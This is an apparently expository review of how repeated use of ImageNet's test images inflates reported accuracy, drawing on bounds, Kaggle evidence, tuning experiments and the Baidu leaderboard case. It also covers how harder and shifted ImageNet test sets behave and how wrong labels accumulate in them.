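
Adaptive overfitting, which comes from choosing networks by their scores on the test images, probably inflates accuracy by well under one percentage point in ordinary ImageNet research. The theoretical worst case is much larger, and the most direct check on ImageNet covered only ResNet-50.

Inflated scores can still rank networks correctly. If tuning adds 0.3 points to every network's accuracy, the order stays the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when some teams tune on the test images more than others, or when two networks are so close in accuracy that chance determines which one scores higher.

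### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a network, and each would classify 75.6% of all ImageNet-style photographs correctly. Their scores on the 50,000 validation images will vary with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, because some versions happen to do better on those images. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 1,000 would score about 0.62 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 0.36 points too high. This inflation would occur even though the developer used the validation images only to score the versions, not to train them.

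This inflation grows slowly if the developer fixes all $k$ classifiers before seeing any score. The largest error in measured accuracy on $n$ images is then of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Inflation can grow much faster if the developer uses earlier scores to design later classifiers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on a two-class test with hidden labels. The attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds a final list by majority vote on each image.

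Each list that the attacker keeps is slightly better than chance on the test images, typically by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. On any one image, the correct label's expected lead in the vote grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt{n}$, while the random variation in the vote grows only as $\sqrt{k}$. Dividing the first by the second gives the order of the final list's advantage over chance:

$$\text{inflation} \sim \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

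The final list is still no better than guessing on new images. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the published score. The final list scored well above 50% on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

In a two-class problem, the most that any strategy can inflate accuracy by testing $k$ classifiers on the same $n$ images is $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a constant factor. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 50{,}000$, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

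### Why 1,000 classes reduce the risk

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes such attacks harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ classes, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the inflation is at most of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k}{mn}},\ \frac{k}{n}\right\}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers, 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, the first term is about 0.45 points and the second is 2 points. The worst case is therefore about 2 points, compared with 14 for two classes.

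An attacker who combines random lists of labels that happen to score well can gain much less accuracy with 1,000 classes than with two, because the scores vary less by chance. On 50,000 images, a random list's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.22 points when there are two classes, and around 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.014 points when there are 1,000.

The 2-point figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the full bound also contains an unspecified constant and a factor of $\log n$, which is about 11 here. The protection from having many classes also weakens as the number of classifiers grows. At 10,000 classifiers, the same formulas give 45 points for two classes and 20 points for 1,000 classes. Feldman and colleagues think tuning across many studies has probably added thousands of evaluations on ImageNet's 50,000 images, so 1,000 classifiers is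 a low estimate.

They also found an attack that inflates accuracy by order $k/n$, but it requires an impractical amount of computation. It recovers the exact labels of a small block of test images from the scores of many random guesses. Their efficient attack, which combines random guesses in a weighted vote, has a proven gain of order $\sqrt{k/(m^2n)}$, or about 0.04 percentage points for 10,000 classifiers.

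These calculations assume that the attacker knows nothing about the labels. In practice, developers start with a network that classifies about three-quarters of the images correctly, and many of the others have only a few plausible classes. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave their attack a standard network's scores for every class on every validation image. The most effective version considered only the network's top two classes for each image, which reduced the task to a two-class problem. It raised accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. This confirms that test scores alone can meaningfully inflate ImageNet accuracy, but the attack was deliberate, and the team thinks a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to do the same by accident.

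### Networks that make similar mistakes

The calculation for the best of 1,000 versions assumed independent mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, tested this assumption on 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to much newer networks. They defined the similarity of two classifiers as the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If two classifiers with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made mistakes independently, their similarity would be

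$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2).$$

This formula gives an average of 0.62 for the 66 classifiers, but the measured average was 0.85. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%.

Similar networks tend to get the same images right by luck, so testing another adds little chance of an unusually high score. With a similarity of 0.85, the expected inflation for the best of 1,000 equally good versions falls from 0.62 points to roughly 0.40. Versions of a single network are usually even more similar. Mania and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.975 in an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10.

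Similarity also makes rankings more reliable than scores, because the chance selection of test images tends to raise or lower similar networks' scores together, which affects the difference between them less. For two networks with 75.6% accuracy, the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.27 percentage points if their mistakes are independent and 0.17 points if their similarity is 0.85.

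Mania and colleagues also calculated how many networks researchers could test on 50,000 images while keeping a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true one. The number is 257,397 without accounting for similarity between networks, and about four times that using the measured similarity. It rises to about 100 million under the further assumption that some images are easy for every network and that mistakes on the rest are independent. This assumption is not quite true because networks also share mistakes on harder images, but the team argues that this probably makes the real number even higher.

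These figures apply to networks that researchers choose before seeing any scores. When each score influences the next choice, the calculation has to include every network that the researchers might have tried after different scores, and their number grows very quickly. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity between networks can still help, but only if a fairly small set of networks resembles all of those possibilities. They did not show that this condition holds for ImageNet research as a whole.

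### Reacting only to clear improvements

Developers are also less likely to overfit if they ignore small differences in score. Blum and Hardt built this principle into a scoring method called the Ladder. When a participant submits a classifier, the Ladder compares the classifier's error with the participant's lowest error so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the last score it reported.

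This cuts off the attack by majority vote, which relies on learning which random lists are slightly better than others. It also limits how often a participant can learn anything new. With a margin of one point, the score can improve at most about 100 times, however many classifiers the participant submits. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error of the best published score is at most of order

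$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Ignoring constants, this bound is about 7 points for 1,000 submissions on 50,000 images and less than 8 points for 100,000. The ordinary two-class bound of $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 14 points for 1,000 submissions and more than 100 points for 100,000, where it rules nothing out. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes one weakness of the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small test sets.

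Anyone can compute ImageNet validation scores exactly, without going through the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may still get some of its protection if they respond only to classifiers that score well above the previous best. This is plausible for published work, where a new method usually needs a visible gain to attract followers, but less so within a project, where developers see every score and may keep a setting that adds 0.1 points. A second version of the Ladder sets its own margin, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. That is about 0.17 points for two typical ImageNet networks, so the Ladder would hide many of the small gains that developers act on.

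### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle provide a natural experiment. The organisers split the test data into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition but see their private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. If participants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. A random split also avoids the differences between old and new photographs that affected ImageNetV2.

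In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Thirty-four of them used ordinary accuracy as the score. In 33 of these, accuracy on the private test data rose almost exactly in step with accuracy on the public test data. In the remaining one, the organisers had not split the data randomly.

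The best submissions are the most likely to be overfitted, so the team also looked at the top 10% separately. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores matched closely in two. Public scores were about one point higher than private scores in the third and about one point lower in the fourth. Larger gaps occurred mainly where the test was very small or the split was not random. One competition had only 90 public test items, and another drew all its test data from seven people.

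Overfitting was small, typically below one percentage point according to Roelofs and colleagues, but may not have been zero. In most of the four largest competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than random splitting should produce, especially among the top submissions. Some of this excess could come from participants using similar models, which the statistical test did not allow for.

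Even small effects can change who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on Higgs boson data in which the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its public results had a sharp peak that was missing from its private results. Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their analysis because chance alone can reorder many teams with nearly equal scores. For example, in a contest to predict the quality of photographs, Blum and Hardt found that only two of the other nine submissions in the public top ten differed significantly from the leader on the private data.

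*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, is more pessimistic and warns that participants can easily overfit the public ranking. However, part of its evidence covers only the competitions with the largest average gaps, so that part cannot show how common such gaps are.

Kaggle's results are reassuring for ImageNet, but Kaggle participants cannot see the labels of the public test set, and each competition eventually ends. ImageNet's validation labels are public, and researchers have used the same images since 2012.

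### Tuning on the validation set is common

Many developers use ImageNet's validation set both to choose settings and to report accuracy, although textbooks advise using separate sets of images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several examples from widely used code. PyTorch's official ImageNet example measures validation accuracy after every pass through the training images and keeps the weights with the highest score. The code for three well-known transformers, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test" in its output. Ross Wightman's timm, a popular collection of image models, presents a search over settings that compares them on the same validation images.

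These examples do not show what share of ImageNet papers involve this kind of tuning, but they matter because other researchers copy the code and build on its results. Dehghani and colleagues point out that developers also reuse settings and trained weights from published models, whose creators presumably reported the best of many versions. A developer who evaluates a new network only once may therefore still benefit from thousands of earlier evaluations on the validation set.

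### An experiment with 36,000 models

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much this kind of tuning inflates accuracy. They used eight models on each of five benchmarks. For each model, they randomly split the data 30 times into training, validation and test sets, and trained the model with 30 random combinations of settings on each split. This gave 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in total.

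On each split they selected one combination by its validation score and another by its test score, and then compared the two on the test set:

$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set, and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ are the settings chosen on the test and validation sets. The difference can never be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test score of all 30 combinations.

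The table gives the range of average inflation across the eight models. The second-to-last column counts the models that would each overtake a rival if only that model were tuned on the test set. The last column counts the pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking that changed places when all eight were tuned on it.

| Benchmark | Inflation (points) | Models that overtake a rival by tuning alone | Pairs that swap when all tune |
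|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D (signals based on handwritten digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20 to 0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26 to 2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of every model, but it hardly changed the ranking when all models were tuned this way. The best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the two pairs that changed places differed by 0.30 points or less. However, when only one model at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 moved up in the ranking. It is therefore unfair to compare a network tuned on the test images with one tuned on separate images, even though each score is only slightly wrong.

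Networks chosen on the CIFAR-10 test set scored higher on it because they happened to do well on those particular images. Fregonara and colleagues retested the selected networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images, and found no meaningful difference between those chosen on the validation set and those chosen on the test set.

ImageNet was not one of the five benchmarks tested. CIFAR-10 is the closest of them, since it also consists of photographs and most of the networks were convolutional. Its inflation of 0.1 to 0.2 points is similar to the 0.25 or so calculated earlier for ImageNet, for the best of 30 equally good versions with a similarity of 0.85. But CIFAR-10 provides only weak evidence about rankings, because the gaps between the eight networks were mostly too large for tuning to change their order. Leading ImageNet networks, however, are often only a few tenths of a point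 apart, about as much as one network's score varies between random seeds.

The experiment also used random search, in which earlier scores do not influence later choices. Developers could overfit more if they study each result before choosing the next settings, or if they try thousands of combinations instead of 30.

### When a benchmark returns several scores

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) makes the stable rankings less reassuring for benchmarks that report more than one score. It studies tests that score a model on several criteria and let users decide how much each one counts. When a test reports a single score, the Ladder gives a developer new information only when a submission sets a new record. With several scores, many more submissions reveal something about the test data, because a model that is mediocre overall can still be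 the best for some combination of weights.

Allouah and Duchi calculated how large the test set must be to keep the best published scores accurate for every choice of weights. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$, but it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With about $\log k$ criteria, the required size is of order $\sqrt{k}$, the same as when developers can request any statistic, so the Ladder no longer has an advantage.

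They then attacked four benchmarks for language models, with five to ten criteria each. Each submission except the last was a random rule for sending each question to one of two existing models, and the last combined the rules that had looked best. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's score on each criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the other, the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when it set a new record.

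Averaged over the four benchmarks, the final submission came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials with separate scores and 49% with the overall score alone. The final submission never came first on the held-out questions. The largest gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions was also bigger with separate scores, at 8.4 points against 4.1 (averages of the 90th percentile over trials).

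The attacks produced wrong rankings because only one competitor exploited the test. Fregonara and colleagues also saw rankings change in that situation. The attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The result does not undermine the evidence on past ImageNet rankings, because those rankings use a single score, top-1 accuracy. It matters more for researchers who now choose networks by several scores at once, such as clean accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy on shifted images.

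### The Baidu case

The best-known dispute over repeated testing on ImageNet concerned the official test server, which allowed each team two submissions a week. In early 2015 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu announced a record top-5 error of 4.58% for a system it described in *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015). The previous results were 4.82% for Google and 4.9% for Microsoft, according to the blog Zbigatron.

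According to the organisers' announcement on the ImageNet site (2015), Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit allowed about 48. Over five days in March, the team made more than 40 submissions. The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months.

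Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised in a message that the organisers published and called the extra submissions a mistake. Baidu then reportedly dismissed him. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reports that he later denied breaking any rules and called the accusation of cheating baseless.

The organisers named two possible advantages. The team could select the luckiest of many similar systems, and it could use the test scores to decide what to develop next. The first advantage was probably small. At an error of 4.6% on 100,000 test images, the best of 200 equally good systems with independent mistakes would look about 0.18 points better than it was, and the best of 48 would look about 0.15 points better. The extra submissions would therefore add only about 0.03 points through lucky selection, compared with Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. The gain would be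 even smaller if the systems made similar mistakes.

The second advantage could have been larger, but nobody can estimate it without knowing how the team changed its system after each score. In either case, the inflation was probably a fraction of a point. An error that small hardly matters for the accuracy itself, but it could have changed the ranking, because Baidu's claimed lead was also a fraction of a point.

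The Ladder would not have solved this problem by itself, because each new account starts with a fresh record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) proves that the number of test images needed to guarantee a given accuracy under the Ladder grows in proportion to how many accounts a participant holds. The organisers would have needed about 30 times as many images for a team with 30 accounts.

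## What do the harder and shifted versions of ImageNet show?

Several test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the images far more than ImageNetV2 does. A ResNet-50 that labels 76% of the validation images correctly scores about 40% or less on each of these sets, and close to zero on one. ImageNet accuracy predicts these scores fairly well among networks trained on similar data, but poorly among networks trained on different data. Two of the sets contain only images that a chosen network got wrong. Selecting images this way also picks up mislabeled ones, because a network that names the object correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

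| Test set | What it contains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | validation photographs with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion | 75 versions of each photograph | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | about 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | objects in controlled poses and against controlled backgrounds | 18,574 in classes shared with ImageNet | 113 |
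| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Hard | images that CLIP got wrong however they were framed | 10,980 | 1,000 |

### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which simulates 15 common kinds of damage to a photograph, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The damage does not depend on the network being tested, so ImageNet-C measures average performance on damaged images, whereas an adversarial attack looks for the worst case.

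Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's top-1 error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

ResNet-50's mean corruption error, the average over the 15 corruptions, is 76.7%. On clean images it makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so corruption removes much of its advantage. ResNet-50 keeps nearly all of that advantage when only the brightness changes (57%), but little under simulated frosted glass (89%).

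A second measure counts only the errors that corruption adds to those a network already makes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on this measure between AlexNet and the ResNets, and possibly a slight decline. The measure puts more accurate networks at a disadvantage, however, because they have more accuracy to lose than AlexNet does.

Later convolutional networks keep more of their accuracy on ImageNet-C. Hesse and colleagues divided average accuracy on ImageNet-C by clean accuracy and got 0.51 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet-21k. Adversarial training did not raise this ratio. Across 11 architectures, the ratio averaged 0.66 with ordinary training and 0.62 with adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance.

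*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated blur is a good guide to real blur, using 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. Results on simulated blur tracked results on real blur. Taesiri and colleagues point out that the makers of ImageNet-C cropped each photograph to the central square before corrupting it, which in some cases removed the object.

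### Drawings, toys and unusual poses

ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as drawings and toys, which are rare in ImageNet's training set because its makers told workers to accept only photographs. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had Mechanical Turk workers select the correct results, and had graduate students check every image. They chose 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, so that any mistake would be serious. ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from these classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions. The 36.1% should be compared with this 92.1% rather than with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because choosing among 200 distinct classes is easier.

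*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced *ImageNet-Sketch*. The researchers searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, took 100 black-and-white results per class and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set contains fewer independent drawings than its size suggests. AlexNet's mistakes on these sketches often have a visible cause. It labelled an Afghan hound as a mop, probably because of the fur, and a stethoscope as a hook, probably because of the curve.

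The renditions that ended up in ImageNet itself are much easier to classify than those in ImageNet-R. Volkov and colleagues marked 410 single-class validation images as toys, drawings or other imitations. The convolutional EfficientNetV2-XL scored 79.0% on them, against 88.8% on all single-class images. The few renditions in ImageNet's validation set may resemble those in its training set more than ImageNet-R's tattoos and origami do.

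Andrei Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to avoid the bias towards typical views of an object in ordinary web search results. Contributors took photographs specifically for the dataset, with controls on the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. But ObjectNet is biased towards objects near the centre of the image. In their zoom experiment, Taesiri and colleagues found that ResNet-50 did up to 23 points better on crops from the centre of ObjectNet images than on crops from elsewhere, compared with a gap of one to five points on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Contributors had used smartphones, whose tall, narrow photographs put the object near the middle with a lot of background around it.

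### Images chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, the dataset described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by downloading photographs for 200 classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the wildlife site iNaturalist. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They limited how often each confusion, such as "lynx" for "Persian cat", could occur, then picked clear single-class images by hand. The dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs. The networks failed on 8,925 of them, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the team chose 80.

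The two filtering networks score zero by design. Networks that took no part in the filtering also did badly at first, which shows that they share weaknesses with ResNet-50. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best convolutional network in the study scored 22.4%. The set is no longer difficult for the strongest models. The best of 103 classifiers that Guo tested in 2026 scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 of its images.

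Background and small objects explain part of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had volunteers crop nearly all the images to the labelled object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%. When the object was kept at about its original size after cropping, accuracy was 16.9%, so removing the background accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gain and enlarging the object for the rest. Part of the gain may be due to how the images were selected. They were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so any change could only raise its score. EfficientNet-B7 gives a fairer estimate because it played no part in the selection, and its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 49.3%.

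ImageNet-A also has a strong centre bias. Taesiri and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small transformer, ViT-B/32, from 9.6% to 24.7% just by enlarging each image and cropping its centre. A transformer that another team trained for robustness scored 24.1%. A model can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A because the images are better framed, without getting better at recognising unusual objects.

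ImageNet-Hard was meant to rule out framing as an explanation. Taesiri and colleagues took images from ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and the other sets in the table. They kept the 13,925 that CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, got wrong on all 324 crops from the zoom experiment. Removing unusable images, doubtful labels and pairs of nearly identical classes left 10,980. ResNet-50 scored 14.7% on these. EfficientNet-L2, also a convolutional network, scored 39.0%, compared with its 88.4% on ImageNet.

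A test set made of images that one network misclassified cannot fairly rank that network against others. CLIP, which was used to filter ImageNet-Hard, scored 1.9% on it, below AlexNet's 7.3%. ResNet-50, which was used to filter ImageNet-A, scored below AlexNet on that set. The filtering may also lower the scores of similar networks, but by less.

### How well does ImageNet accuracy predict the other scores?

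Taesiri and colleagues also tested six networks on five of the sets with the standard crop.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 32.1% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 27.0% | 16.8% | 28.3% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 0.2% |
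| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 41.3% | 26.8% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 71.3% |

Among the four convolutional networks, the ranking on ObjectNet matches the ranking on ImageNet. On renditions and sketches, the only change is that ResNet-18 overtakes VGG-16. But ImageNet accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on the other datasets. The networks in the last three rows are within one point of each other on ImageNet and as much as 52 points apart on renditions. Even ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, both trained on ImageNet's labels, rank in opposite orders on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

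CLIP's training data are an obvious reason for its lead. It learned from 400 million captioned web images, which probably include many drawings and sketches, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for it. The data may not fully explain the lead, because Hesse and colleagues found that models trained on images and text beat other models trained on similarly large datasets.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, researchers fit a line through the scores of ordinary networks and ask how far another network lies above it. Guo credits this measure, called effective robustness, to Taori and colleagues (2020). In Guo's version, with $\text{logit}(A) = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$ and $\sigma$ as its inverse,

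$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shifted}} - \sigma\big(a + b\,\text{logit}(A_{\text{ImageNet}})\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from networks trained on ImageNet's labels. A network that improves on both test sets at the usual rate scores zero.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report that Taori and colleagues concluded that higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data improve results on naturally shifted images, while methods such as augmentation do not. Tests on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A show that whether each of these changes helps depends on the shift. The table combines results from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues and from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues.

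| Network | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 2.2% |
| trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% | 2.3% |
| trained on mixtures of altered copies (AugMix) | 92.9% | 41.1% | 3.8% |
| first trained on ImageNet-21k | 93.0% | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| adversarially trained | 74.9% | 31.4% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 6.1% |

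Repainting the training photographs raises accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 5.4 points, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point. It makes the network rely less on texture, which renditions change most, but it does almost nothing for accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on ten times as many labelled photographs helps on ImageNet-A but hardly at all on renditions. The gains from repainting contradict the claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts, but they do not extend to every shift.

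In the broadest recent comparison, which covered 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to keep a larger share of it on renditions, sketches and three sets of stylised images. This agrees with a correlation that Miller and colleagues reported in 2021. There are large exceptions, mostly due to training. The A1 training recipe cut the share kept on the shifted sets from 0.52 to 0.31 without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled images, raised the share from 0.58 to 0.73 over 25 architectures but added only three points of ImageNet accuracy. Convolutional networks kept a share of 0.54, compared with 0.62 for transformers of similar size and equal ImageNet accuracy.

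Practical tasks outside ImageNet involve other kinds of shift. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks to sort Google Street View pictures of shopfronts into 20 types of business, using North American pictures taken in 2019 with a new camera. Pictures from earlier years or an older camera had little effect on the error rate, but French shopfronts roughly doubled it. None of the augmentation methods helped much with the French pictures, including those that had worked on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so a good ImageNet-R score would have been little use in predicting this failure. Architecture and shop design differ visibly between the regions, while the augmentation methods mainly change texture and fine detail.

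### Why selecting failures collects wrong labels

Selecting images that networks get "wrong" picks out wrongly labelled photographs as well as difficult ones. The clearest case is the set of images that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong, where 61% of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. Guo also tried hundreds of other filters, using 103 classifiers in all.

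Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels before filtering, $f$ the share of all images that survive, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

ReImageNet gives a definite verdict on 48,912 images, of which 5,410 have wrong labels, so $\pi = 0.111$. All 66 classifiers fail on 1,833 of the 48,912, so $f = 0.0375$. About 1,118 of these survivors have wrong labels, which makes $c = 1{,}118/5{,}410 = 0.207$, and

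$$\theta = \frac{0.111 \times 0.207}{0.0375} \approx 0.61.$$

The filter keeps only 20.7% of the wrongly labelled images, but these make up most of the images it keeps because it keeps only about 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones.

Stricter filters raise the share of wrong labels fairly steadily, by a factor of about 1.34 each time additional classifiers halve the number of images left. One ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.5% of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Going from 23.5% of the images to 3.75% takes about 2.65 halvings, so the predicted share of wrong labels is $0.28 \times 1.34^{2.65}$, or about 61%.

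Guo fitted curves of this kind to the 66 classifiers and tested them on filters made from two other families of models. The predictions were off by 2.4 points on average. They were less accurate on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, the curve predicted wrong labels on 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed, but a separate human relabelling found them on 67%. Anyone building a test set would therefore need to check a sample of the images left after filtering directly.

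### Wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could match most of those images to ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 images with a definite verdict, 32% showed no object from any class that ImageNet-Hard accepts as correct. After removing 2,280 images with doubtful labels, Taesiri and colleagues had estimated by inspection that ImageNet-Hard as a whole had 14.7% label noise. They also accepted ReaL's classes as additional answers, but 93% of the matched images still had only the original label, so this rarely helped.

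One volunteer checked the labels of 200 images from the sketches, ObjectNet photographs and other sources without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and found 41% of those labels wrong. This figure is much less certain than the 32%. The same person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on test images with known answers, which suggests that 41% is too low. However, ObjectNet's labels record what the contributor photographed, so some that the volunteer judged wrong may be correct labels for unrecognisable objects.

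### Why ImageNet-A is different

The same volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the ImageNet-A images they could judge, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole, and the interval includes the 6.5% for the same 200 classes in ImageNet. The estimate is rough because the volunteer couldn't judge 60 of the 200 images. The share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 are labeled correctly, to 37%, if none are.

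Part of the explanation is that the filtering networks could choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to validation images from those classes, 2.3% survived and 24% of the survivors had wrong labels, compared with the 60% predicted from the curve. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% survived and 28% had wrong labels. The restriction to 200 classes therefore made images less likely to survive, but it affected correctly and incorrectly labelled images about equally. The released set's lower figure of 10% is probably largely due to the final selection by hand, in which the team kept only 80 of 1,452 dragonflies. Li and colleagues still found an image labelled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance, and eyeshades labelled as cucumber.

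Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in the derived sets without new human labels. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and the larger SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer and measured how often that answer contradicted the label. They then subtracted the rate at which the two models' shared answers were wrong on ImageNet, according to ReImageNet. Finally, they multiplied the difference by the number of images on which the models agreed to estimate a minimum number of wrong labels.

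| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Shared answer contradicts the label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Estimated minimum share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 of 10,000 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 of 7,500 | 14.8% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 of 30,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 of 50,889 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
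| ObjectNet | 11,916 of 18,574 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

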